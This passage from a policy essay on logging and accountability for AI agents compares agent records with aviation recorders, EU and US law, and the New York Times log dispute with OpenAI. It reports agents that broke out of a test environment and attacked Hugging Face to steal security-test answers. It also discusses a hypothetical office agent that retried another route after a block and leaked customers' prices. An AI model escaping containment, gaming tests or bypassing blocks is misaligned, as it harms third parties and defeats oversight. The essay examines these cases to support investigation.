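2. What caused a step lies partly inside the model, and the written reasoning may not reflect it.
3. Whether a step was wrong depends on a standard that comes from outside the record.
4. So a complete and true record can leave open both why the agent acted and whether it should have.

Ananny and Crawford distinguish between seeing a system and understanding it. Google's photo app once labelled Black people as gorillas, and face-recognition software from HP repeatedly failed on dark skin. The engineers had total access to the designs and still could not say precisely where the problem arose. Ananny and Crawford want investigators to examine the people, rules and habits around the software as well as the software itself. Kroll (2018), however, argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that algorithms are fundamentally understandable.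 If he is right, investigators may still have to study the system to understand it, because a longer list of its actions would not explain it.

Advocates can reply that many disputes don't depend on why the agent acted. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) calls an agent's explanation of itself a "post-hoc mirage" and says regulators should rely only on what the surrounding software captured at the time. It also favours strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm even if no one proves it was careless. Under such a rule, the 40 customers would need to show that their prices reached Halden Ltd, and line 5 would hardly matter. Where liability depends on fault, the gap remains. That is no reason to stop recording, but a firm cannot close the gap by recording more.

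### A proof in place of disclosure

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing how software grants visas, approves loans or picks taxpayers for audit is neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability. They propose a different way to settle whether a decision was proper.

Disclosing a program's code and rules is not enough for oversight. Even experts struggle to predict from its code what a program will do. A rejected applicant who sees the rule still can't tell whether the agency used it in her case. If the software makes random choices, an official can run it repeatedly until it gives the answer he wants.

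Their alternative makes disclosure unnecessary in many cases. The agency first publishes cryptographic commitments to the rule, the facts of the case and the decision. Each commitment is a code that, like the fingerprints in a hash chain, fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. The agency then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets anyone check that this rule applied to these facts gives this decision, without seeing any of the three. If the commitment to the rule is the same in every case, the agency applied the same rule to everyone. A court can still order the agency to disclose the files.

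They apply this to the American lottery that awards about 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw to check it, and publishing the applications would have exposed the applicants. Under their scheme, the State Department would commit to its code and the applications, draw its random numbers from a source it could not control alone, and publish a proof with the results. They admit it would be harder to prove that officials had not added invented applicants.

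Something similar might suit the 40 customers, who want to know that the firm followed its rules but should not see one another's prices. It would work better for the checks and approvals around an agent than for the model itself, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules.

The method proves what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that the same announced rules applied in every case. They acknowledge that the rules may still be bad. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to them, Kim (2017) adds that bias often comes from social processes outside the code, where technical tools cannot guarantee its absence. In the office agent's case, suppose the firm's rule was only that somebody must approve any email with a price table in its body. Reyes's click would satisfy that rule, and the proof would correctly show that the firm had followed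 its own procedure in sending 40 customers' prices to Halden Ltd.

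## The case for protected records, drawn from flight recorders

Supporters of the third position want agents to record a great deal, under fixed rules about who may read the records and for what purpose. If Reyes's firm avoids reading its logs because a court could use them against it, lawmakers could limit what a court may use. Supporters usually cite aviation as the model. Airliners have carried voice recorders since the 1960s, and pilots accept them partly because the law restricts what anyone may do with the recordings.

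### What the two recorders capture

An airliner has two recorders. The flight data recorder stores speed, altitude, engine performance, control positions and other measurements, usually several times a second. American rules require it to record at least 88 types of measurement. The cockpit voice recorder stores sound from the pilots' microphones and another microphone above them.

Investigators use cockpit sound for much more than conversation, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, explains in its final rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). Engine noise helps them work out engine speed, and clicks, pops and warning tones help them time events. Pilots also say aloud what they intend to do, which no instrument measures.

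The tool calls and results in the office log are like flight data, because they show what happened. The instruction in line 1 and the written reasoning in line 5 are more like the voice recording, because they suggest what a person or the agent was trying to do. Aviation law puts much tighter limits on voice recordings than on flight data.

### From two hours to 25

A cockpit voice recorder runs in a loop, recording over its oldest audio. Early models kept 30 minutes, and later ones two hours. A serious crash usually cuts the power, which stops the loop and preserves the last two hours. After a lesser incident the power stays on, so the recorder keeps overwriting until someone switches it off.

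In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a Boeing 737 MAX 9, soon after it left Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely. Nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, so it recorded over the audio of the whole event.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, had been asking for 25-hour recorders since 2018. It made the request because of a near miss at San Francisco in July 2017. An Air Canada crew, cleared to land on a runway, lined up with a taxiway instead and descended to 100 feet, passing over two other aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline understood how serious this was, the recording had been overwritten, and the NTSB had no direct evidence of how the crew had made its decisions. According to the FAA, the NTSB listed 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003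 and 2018, and overwriting hampered at least 14 more investigations over roughly the next five years.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, adopted a 25-hour standard in 2016 for large commercial aircraft built from 2021. The FAA proposed its own rule in December 2023, a month before the Alaska incident, and Congress made the requirement law in May 2024. In the United States, airliners built since 16 May 2025 must keep 25 hours of sound. Airlines have until 16 May 2030 to refit older ones, according to the FAA's August 2026 notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*. Until it is refitted, an older airliner can lawfully keep only the last two hours. Many smaller aircraft need the longer recorder only if built after February 2027 or February 2029, depending on weight.

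The extra recording is cheap. The FAA estimated that it would add no more than about $5,200 to the cost of a new aircraft, though refitting an old one requires a new recorder, which costs about $25,000.

An agent's record has to last longer than it takes somebody to notice a problem. Halden's buyer telephoned the day after the email, and even a 25-hour loop might have erased the office log by then. But the loop also protects pilots, because a day after an uneventful flight nobody can listen to what they said. Agent logs kept for 30 days or six years give no comparable protection to the people whose messages they contain.

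### Who may use a recording

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main international treaty on civil aviation, the sole aim of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The investigating country must keep voice recordings, witness statements and similar material out of other proceedings, such as criminal trials, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the likely harm to current and future investigations. Countries must also keep cockpit audio from the public.

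American law gives courts more discretion. Under 49 U.S.C. 1114, the NTSB may not publish a cockpit recording but must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. Under 49 U.S.C. 1154, someone suing an airline normally cannot use discovery to get the recording or the unpublished parts of the transcript. But a judge can review them in private and order their release if the published parts are not enough for a fair trial. The judge must then limit their use to that case. Section 1154 also bars the use of the NTSB's reports on the causes of accidents in suits for damages, although the NTSB's regulations allow lawyers to use its investigators' factual reports.

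This partly answers the worry that a log that cannot be used in a lawsuit would not help the other 40 customers. If similar rules covered the office agent, an investigator would publish what the email contained, when the software blocked the first attempt, and who approved the second. The customers could rely on those facts in court. They would see the written reasoning, or Reyes's other messages to the agent, only if a judge read them first and decided that a fair trial required it.

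Airline passengers also depend less on recordings than the 40 customers would. The Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, requires the airline to pay for a passenger's death or injury up to a set limit, even if nobody proves fault. To avoid paying damages above that limit, the airline usually has to show that it was not negligent. Restricting evidence hurts victims much less when the other side has the burden of proof.

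### Reading the data from ordinary flights

Many airlines also study flight data when nothing has gone wrong, a practice known in the United States as flight operational quality assurance. Software checks each flight's data against set limits and flags problems such as an aircraft flying too fast or too high shortly before landing. Analysts then look for patterns across many flights without seeing the crews' names. If they need to know why something happened, a "gatekeeper", often a pilot from the union, can identify the crew and ask them.

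Airlines join these programmes voluntarily, and in return the FAA promises not to use data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. ICAO's standards require operators of large commercial aircraft to have such a programme and require the programme to be non-punitive.

The FAA's promise is the closest thing in aviation to an answer to the fear that firms will avoid looking at their own logs. With a similar promise, Reyes's firm could search every run for agents that try another route after a refusal, and fix the problem without a regulator fining it for what it found. But the FAA's promise doesn't bind a court hearing a passenger's claim, so a similar one wouldn't resolve the worry of the firm in the earlier example, which was about the next injured customer's lawyer.

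The method also depends on limits that software can check. It is easy to write a program that flags a plane flying too fast at 500 feet, and nearly as easy to write one that flags an agent trying again after a block, if the log marks blocks and retries. It is much harder to write one that detects when an agent has sent something the customer should not have seen, which is what went wrong in the office.

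### Why pilots object to longer recordings

The rules have not convinced all flight crews. The FAA received 114 submissions on its proposal for 25-hour cockpit recordings, and 37 commenters raised privacy concerns. Several pilots' unions feared the unauthorized release of recordings. The Teamsters union and some individual commenters expected crews to talk less openly if employers might misread their conversations, which they considered dangerous because crews avoid mistakes by speaking up. Others pointed out that a 25-hour recording would often include earlier flights unrelated to the incident. The Independent Pilots Association complained that some countries use cockpit recordings in criminal cases despite Annex 13.

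The FAA replied that its rules forbid it to use a recording to fine pilots or act against their licences, and that nobody had reported the agency misusing or leaking a recording. It decided that the safety benefit outweighed the privacy concerns about recordings in its control. But investigators eventually return the recorder to its owner, and the FAA acknowledged that it has no authority over what an airline then does with the recording.

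This leaves a serious gap, since an employer may be the listener a pilot fears most. The gap would be worse for an agent's log, because Reyes's firm would hold her messages from the start. A rule that kept them from customers and regulators would not stop her manager from using them to discipline her.

It is unclear whether crews talk less. Neither the objections that the FAA summarises nor its reply includes measurements. The fear is plausible, given that the Chinese factory workers hid their best methods from managers, but pilots have worked with voice recorders for decades, and it is hard to say how much 23 more hours of recording would change their behaviour.

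### EgyptAir 990: the same data and two causes

Protection is supposed to give investigators the full record and time to study it, but they may still disagree about what it means, as they did after the crash of EgyptAir Flight 990. The Boeing 767 crashed into the Atlantic off Massachusetts on 31 October 1999, killing all 217 people on board. The crash happened in international waters, and Egypt handed the investigation to the NTSB.

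The NTSB concluded in *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) that the relief first officer's control inputs caused the aircraft to dive, but it could not determine why he made them. In its own 200-page analysis, the Egyptian team argued that the recorded data also fitted a double failure in the devices that move the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose. The team called this failure plausible but conceded that it could not confirm it. In 2002, the aviation journalist David Learmount wrote that the two sides agreed only on the path the aircraft had followed.

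The argument continued despite the voice recording. In it, the relief first officer repeats a phrase that the NTSB translated as "I rely on God". Some people took this as a sign of what he was about to do, but many Egyptians replied that it is an everyday expression.

Both teams had loyalties that might have influenced them. The NTSB is an agency of the country that built the aircraft, and the Egyptian government owned the airline. Each team reached the conclusion that suited its own country. That doesn't show that either was wrong, but an official investigator with full access isn't necessarily neutral.

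### Air India 171: an exchange without an explanation

Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed less than a minute after leaving Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report a month later.

The flight data showed that both engines' fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" about three seconds after takeoff, according to OPB's *Preliminary report says fuel switches were cut off* (2025). The switches moved one second apart. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other answers that he didn't. The AAIB gave only this paraphrase and, as Air Data News pointed out, did not identify the speakers.

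The exchange is consistent with one of the pilots moving the switches, on purpose or by mistake, and with neither touching them. A recording accurately captures a denial, but investigators still have to decide whether to believe it. They face much the same problem with an agent's written reasoning.

Others soon offered their own explanations. The Wall Street Journal, as Air Data News relayed it, cited people familiar with early official assessments who thought the recording suggested that a pilot had shut off the fuel by hand. The Federation of Indian Pilots argued that its simulator tests pointed to an electrical or systems failure, as Chitra reported in *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash*. In July 2026 the Indian government told parliament that investigators had found nothing wrong with the locking mechanism of the fuel switches, according to IANS's *No defect found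 in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). Investigators were still examining the thrust control module.

The captain's father, the pilots' federation and a safety group asked India's Supreme Court for an independent inquiry. The safety group's lawyer complained that three of AAIB's five investigators came from the aviation regulator (Mehta, *Air India AI 171 Crash*). AAIB opposed the petitions, telling the court that Indian law imposes an "absolute statutory prohibition" on disclosing cockpit audio to the public (Yadav, *Air India crash report likely in Oct*). It would not give the audio to an outside committee either (The Pioneer, *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready*, 2026). In mid-November 2026, 17 months after the crash, the government asked the court for another two to three weeks to finish (Roy, *Air India crash probe nearing completion*). The final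 report had still not appeared, and the cause remained officially unknown.

The case counts against the strictest kind of protection. AAIB itself published an extract that shaped public opinion about the pilots, and secrecy prevented anyone else from checking it against the rest of the recording. The American arrangement is better in this respect, since NTSB has to publish the relevant parts of the transcript and a judge can order further disclosure.

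Advocates of recording everything could cite both crashes as support. A camera pointed at the controls might have shown whose hands, if anyone's, were on them, though not why. The NTSB has recommended cockpit cameras since 2000, and pilots' unions have resisted. So even with strong legal protection, some of the people being observed will refuse the recording that investigators want most.

### Black boxes for robots and agents

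In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that every robot or autonomous system carry an equivalent of the flight data recorder, continuously storing what its sensors detect and relevant information about its internal state. Investigators could use the record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident. Winfield and Jirotka also wanted the box to help establish responsibility. Annex 13 deliberately keeps that goal separate from investigation, so anyone who adopts the recorder from aviation still has to decide whether to adopt the restrictions as well.

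Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan's *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) is more specific about what investigators of agents would need. It sorts the causes of incidents into system factors, such as how the developer trained the model; contextual factors, such as the agent's instructions and tools; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request. In the office case, training that rewarded finishing tasks regardless of the consequences would be a system factor. Access to 41 customers' records would be a contextual factor, and mistaking rule 14 for a complaint about file formats would be a cognitive factor.

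Investigators cannot tell from the log alone which of these explanations is right. Ezell and colleagues therefore want them to have activity logs, documentation of the system, access to it, and information about its tools. They observe that existing incident reports rely mostly on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. They propose that developers and deployers keep that material and give it to investigators on request, which is similar to how aviation treats voice recordings.

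METR, the AI evaluator, made a broader appeal in the summer of 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a security test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

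METR wants investigators to establish what the agents did, how their reasoning changed, whether they tried to deceive people, and which parts of their training might have encouraged the behaviour. The investigators would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves. They would also search the training data for similar incidents, and might remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests quicker, narrower investigations to give the public the basic facts first.

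Investigators can run an AI model again, which they cannot do with a pilot. They could show the office agent the refusal in line 4 a thousand times, vary the wording of the error message, and count how often it tried another route. The results would be much better evidence than line 5 of what caused the original retry, though they would not prove it.

### Where the comparison fails

Airliner crashes are rare and obvious, but agents complete vast numbers of runs, and a harmful one may look like all the others. The Hugging Face attack involved about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, yet according to The Decoder at least a week passed after the first bad behaviour before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. An aviation-style system starts when somebody reports an accident, so using one for agents would first require somebody to find the harmful run.

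An incident involving an AI agent also leaves no wreckage to check the record against. The Air India investigators could take the fuel switches apart and compare them with the recorded data. An agent may leave only other records, such as an email in a mailbox or a tool vendor's log, and those soon expire. The closest equivalent to wreckage is the model itself, which the developer can change or withdraw.

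AI agents also have no equivalent of the NTSB, a standing investigator with permanent staff and legal power to take the evidence. METR has expertise, but it depends on companies to let it in, and OpenAI set the terms of METR's later investigation there.

After a crash, the NTSB usually takes possession of the recorder, which was sealed inside the aircraft. But the record of an agent's run normally stays with the developer or deployer whose conduct is in question. An investigator who asks Reyes's firm for its log gets only what the firm chooses to hand over, unless someone outside the firm has a copy.

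The most important difference, I would suggest, is often overlooked: the 

people whom the protection serves. Aviation's rules mainly shield pilots, who might otherwise keep quiet in the cockpit or refuse to help investigators. An agent has no job or licence to lose, so a similar rule would mostly shield the firm. That is a fair bargain only if firms respond by recording more and reading what they record. If they would have done so anyway, the 40 customers would give up evidence and get nothing for it.

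### Where the three positions disagree

The disagreements come down to five points, most of them factual enough for evidence to bear on.

| Disputed point | Record everything | Complete records mislead or burden | Protected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law rewards | Penalties for missing records push firms to keep them | Good records give opponents evidence against the firm that kept them | Lawmakers can change the reward by limiting how courts use records |
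| Whether firms look less | Automatic recording leaves firms little choice about what exists | Firms that fear lawsuits avoid reading their own logs | Firms will look if routine reviews cannot be used to punish them |
| Whether anyone can read the record | Software can search it, and people can read the relevant part | Reviewers run out of time, and software needs to know what to look for | Software scans ordinary runs, and trained investigators study the serious cases |
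| Who chooses the extract | Each side can answer the other's extract if both have the full record | Someone with a stake usually chooses, often after a bad outcome | An independent investigator chooses, and a judge can order more |
| Whether the record explains | More detail rules out more of the possible causes | The cause may lie inside the model, and the standard for judging it lies outside the record | Investigators add interviews, documents and reruns of the model |

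## What the law requires to be kept and how courts use it

No general law in the European Union or the United States requires a firm to keep a complete record of what its agents do, though logging rules cover some sectors and some risky uses of AI. Elsewhere, a firm's reasons to keep or avoid records come mostly from how courts treat a party that has a log, has lost one or never made one. Advocates of recording expect courts to penalize firms for missing records, while critics expect firms to lose cases because they kept good ones. Both happen in some lawsuits, and the outcome often depends largely on when the record disappeared.

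### Logging under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires logging only for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as lifts. The hiring agent that Chan and colleagues described would be high-risk. An agent that writes renewal offers to business customers almost certainly would not, so the Act would not require Reyes's firm to log anything.

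Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For most systems, the Act does not list the fields a log must contain, so the developer has to judge whether, for example, the text of an outgoing message is relevant. A log with tool names and times but no message text might well be enough to comply.

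Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places. Their logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Some compliance guides, including BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, present much the same list as the minimum for every high-risk system, which is stricter than the law.

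Article 19 requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the firm's own control, so neither firm has to obtain logs that a tool vendor holds. Both apply unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

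None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

### What the Product Liability Directive does to a silent defendant

Regulators enforce the AI Act with fines, but the Act gives injured people no right to compensation. Some of them can claim it under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for damage that a defect causes.

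The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

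The court can also demand the evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable" form, if the cost is proportionate. This partly addresses Ananny and Crawford's complaint about disclosures too bulky to use. A developer that delivered a hundred thousand spans might have to sort and explain them, although deciding how to sort them would give it an advantage.

If the evidence still doesn't settle the matter, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both when the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, for instance because the technology is complex. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, and a good log may be the best way to do so. A developer whose agent usually behaves well therefore has a reason to record the agent's actions.

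The weak spot is the phrase "at the defendant's disposal". Read literally, it gives developers a reason not to keep logs, because a developer that withholds a log faces a presumption of defect, while one that never kept a log has nothing to withhold. The presumption for difficult cases partly offsets this. So does another provision, under which a court presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product without the logging functions that the law requires. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the maker of an emergency-call triage system that could not log its operation might start a lawsuit with the presumption against it. An agent outside the high-risk list would have no logging requirement to break.

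The minimum period for keeping logs is also much shorter than the time allowed for suing. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, while an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and in most cases up to ten years in total.

One provision should ease worries about moral crumple zones, because it keeps the manufacturer's liability to the injured person the same even if a third party also contributed to the damage. If a defective agent and a hasty approver together cause an injury, the developer cannot reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the approver.

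But the directive would not help the 40 customers. It compensates only natural persons, and only for injury, damage to property that is not used purely for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of non-professional data. It does not cover a leaked price list. A firm is also not liable under the directive merely because it used someone else's defective agent, although the firm that deploys an agent often has the most complete log.

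In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the developers and users of high-risk systems to disclose and preserve evidence, in some cases before a lawsuit began. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. National law therefore still governs fault claims about AI, and countries differ a good deal on how much evidence one party can get from the other. The proposed disclosure orders covered only high-risk systems, so they probably would not have applied to Reyes's firm anyway.

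### Discovery and lost evidence in the United States

American courts give litigants much wider access. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, each side can demand any unprivileged information relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Courts judge proportionality by the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the evidence would help, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit. The rule does not shield an agent's log the way aviation law shields cockpit recordings. A party can also subpoena outsiders such as tool vendors, though a federal privacy law restricts what email providers may hand over.

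A party must start preserving evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Before then it can usually delete its logs on whatever schedule it likes, unless a sector's rules forbid it. Rule 37(e) governs what happens if electronic evidence disappears after that point. A court works through these questions:

1. Should the party have preserved the information for the lawsuit?
2. Did it lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps?
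3. Is it impossible to restore or replace the information from another source?
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If so, the court can order measures to cure the harm, but no more than that.
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the evidence? Only then can the court presume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the case against the party outright.

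The answer to the last question often determines the penalty for a missing log. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the federal appeals court in New York confirmed that even gross carelessness does not justify the most severe penalties.

Rule 37(e) also applies only to information that once existed. If a firm leaves OpenTelemetry's recording of message text off, which is the default, the rule does not apply because no text has been lost. American procedural rules penalize deletion at the wrong time much more readily than sparse records, so there is good reason to worry that firms will avoid creating evidence.

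### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The best-known dispute over AI records concerns a chatbot. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles. Other publishers and authors brought similar suits, which a federal court in New York now handles together. The Times also complained that ChatGPT reproduced its articles for users, so ChatGPT's past answers were evidence, and OpenAI was routinely deleting some of them.

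In January 2025 the news publishers asked the court to stop this. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who manages the evidence, refused to order wholesale preservation but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not told her whether it would preserve them without a court order. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to keep and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

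The order affected users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and many business customers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not affect Enterprise customers or firms whose zero data retention agreements left nothing to preserve.

OpenAI objected that the publishers were speculating, and that the order forced it to break its promises to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Most people who delete chats probably have ordinary or private reasons. But if even a few were hiding infringement, the chats that remained would be a biased sample.

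In October the two sides agreed to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which ended the general duty to save new data as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already saved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to preserve future logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had named. The agreement did not change either side's duties under Rule 37(e).

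By then the parties were arguing about how much OpenAI should hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted. According to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), OpenAI spent more than two months removing personal details from the sample, then proposed in October to run keyword searches and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

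In an *Order* of 7 November 2025, Wang required OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She found that OpenAI had not explained why removing personal details, together with an existing order restricting the use of the evidence, would not protect its users. She also cited a California case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to give music publishers an entire sample of five million records. OpenAI (2025) appealed to Stein, arguing that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the claims about ChatGPT's outputs. It later added, in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, that Anthropic had been willing to produce its records and had set no precedent for anyone else.

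Stein sided with Wang on 5 January 2026. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The defence depends partly on whether the copy competes with the original. As the National Law Review explains, conversations with no copied articles could still show whether ChatGPT's answers were replacing the publishers' work. Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but he thought the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and the restrictions on use protected those interests sufficiently. He also reasoned that users, unlike people whose phones are tapped, had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

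One fear is that whoever holds a record will disclose only the parts that make them look good. In this case, OpenAI wanted to choose what to disclose, but the court did not let it. The publishers got a sample they could search themselves, which meant a considerable loss of privacy for other people.

The first version of the sample, in December 2025, contained 19 billion redactions that OpenAI had made with an AI tool. Wang told OpenAI that the data was "unusable", and OpenAI provided a version with fewer redactions in January. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

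In July, the publishers asked the judge to sanction OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and compressed tens of billions more into an unsearchable form. They also allege that deletions continued after the May 2025 order, forcing OpenAI to replace over a million conversations chosen for the sample. They accuse OpenAI of telling the court for two years that it could not search its logs for their articles when it had already done so. They want the judge to find that the logs show, or would have shown, systematic copying, and to bind the jury to that finding.

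These are one side's accusations, and much of the evidence is blacked out in the public copy of the memorandum. But Wang said at a hearing in February that there was "an ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied with her May order. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI also accuses the Times of deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. In early November the publishers were waiting to hear whether the judge would decide the copyright claims without a trial, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

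The law firm Anderson Kill suggested in *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025) that the dispute might become the first significant test of whether litigants can demand AI systems' logs. The rulings in New York and California, though, concern chatbot conversations, not records of an agent's tool calls and approvals. Rule 26 does not distinguish between the two, so a judge would probably order a firm to produce a relevant agent log too.

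The privacy objection may be stronger for agents. Stein relied partly on ChatGPT users having chosen to submit their words. The 40 customers submitted nothing to the office agent, but its log contains their prices, which the agent took from a database.

### When the law says to keep less

Wang's order explicitly ruled out privacy laws as an excuse for deletion, which put it in conflict with European law in particular. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a firm to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). People can also ask a firm to erase their data, but the firm can refuse if EU or national law obliges it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for legal claims. An American court's order does not by itself create such an obligation, so a firm that obeys one needs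 another justification for keeping the data.

OpenAI obeyed the order while it appealed, and the October agreement then excluded European data. Whether a chat deleted in the summer of 2025 still exists may therefore depend on whether the user was in Europe.

The conflict is milder inside the EU. The AI Act requires logs of events, which need not include the full text of messages, and its six-month minimum for keeping them gives way to data protection law. A firm can keep the tool, time, approver and result of each step for years and delete the message text after a month. This is a reasonable compromise for privacy, but it weakens the record of what the office agent did wrong. Seven months later, the log would still show that Reyes approved an email after a block, but not that the email contained 41 customers' prices.

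The GDPR also supports the idea that rules should settle in advance what a record is for. A firm that collects personal data for one purpose can't freely use it for another. If Reyes's firm told its staff that it kept agent logs to investigate incidents, it would need a further legal basis to use them to rate sales managers. The FAA's rules on cockpit recordings put no such limit on airlines.

Data minimisation also gives a firm a respectable reason to keep very little, whatever its real motive. A judge or regulator cannot easily tell from a 30-day deletion schedule whether the firm adopted it to protect its customers or itself.

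### Brokers have to keep the message and check it

American securities firms work under much stricter rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or themselves, to keep copies of communications about their business for at least three years, and to keep them easy to reach for the first two. Firms must store electronic records either so that nobody can alter them or with an audit trail that lets the firm recreate the original after any change. If Reyes worked for a broker-dealer and the email concerned its securities business, the firm would have to keep it for at least three years whether she or an agent wrote it.

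Regulators can impose these penalties even when no one has suffered a loss. Since 2021, American regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion for letting staff do business on private messaging apps without the firm keeping a record. These fines deter firms from failing to keep records, and ordinary litigation has no comparable deterrent.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises broker-dealers, also requires them to have procedures for reviewing the correspondence they keep, though they can concentrate on the riskier messages. FINRA applies its existing rules to AI. It warned in its annual oversight report of December 2025 that agents may act beyond their user's intentions, and that their multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, and where a person should stay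 involved. For generative AI generally, it mentioned storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was in use.

That is guidance, not a new duty. The old rules clearly cover an email to a client. They less clearly cover the agent's written reasoning, discarded drafts or database queries, which may not count as business communications. Even in this sector, a firm could probably keep everything the rules clearly require and still have no record of why the agent sent an email.

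### The office agent in court

Suppose the 40 customers sue Reyes's firm. They can prove the leak without any log, because the email is in Halden Ltd's mailbox. If the firm had promised by contract to keep their prices confidential, the email may be enough to prove a breach in either system. The customers would still have to prove that the leak cost them money, perhaps by showing that Halden used the prices to undercut them.

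Without such a promise, the customers would usually need to prove fault, and many courts are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. The customers' best evidence of carelessness is in the log, which records the database query, the block and Reyes's quick approval. The table compares what would happen to them with and without this evidence, on the assumption that they must prove fault.

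| State of the log | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
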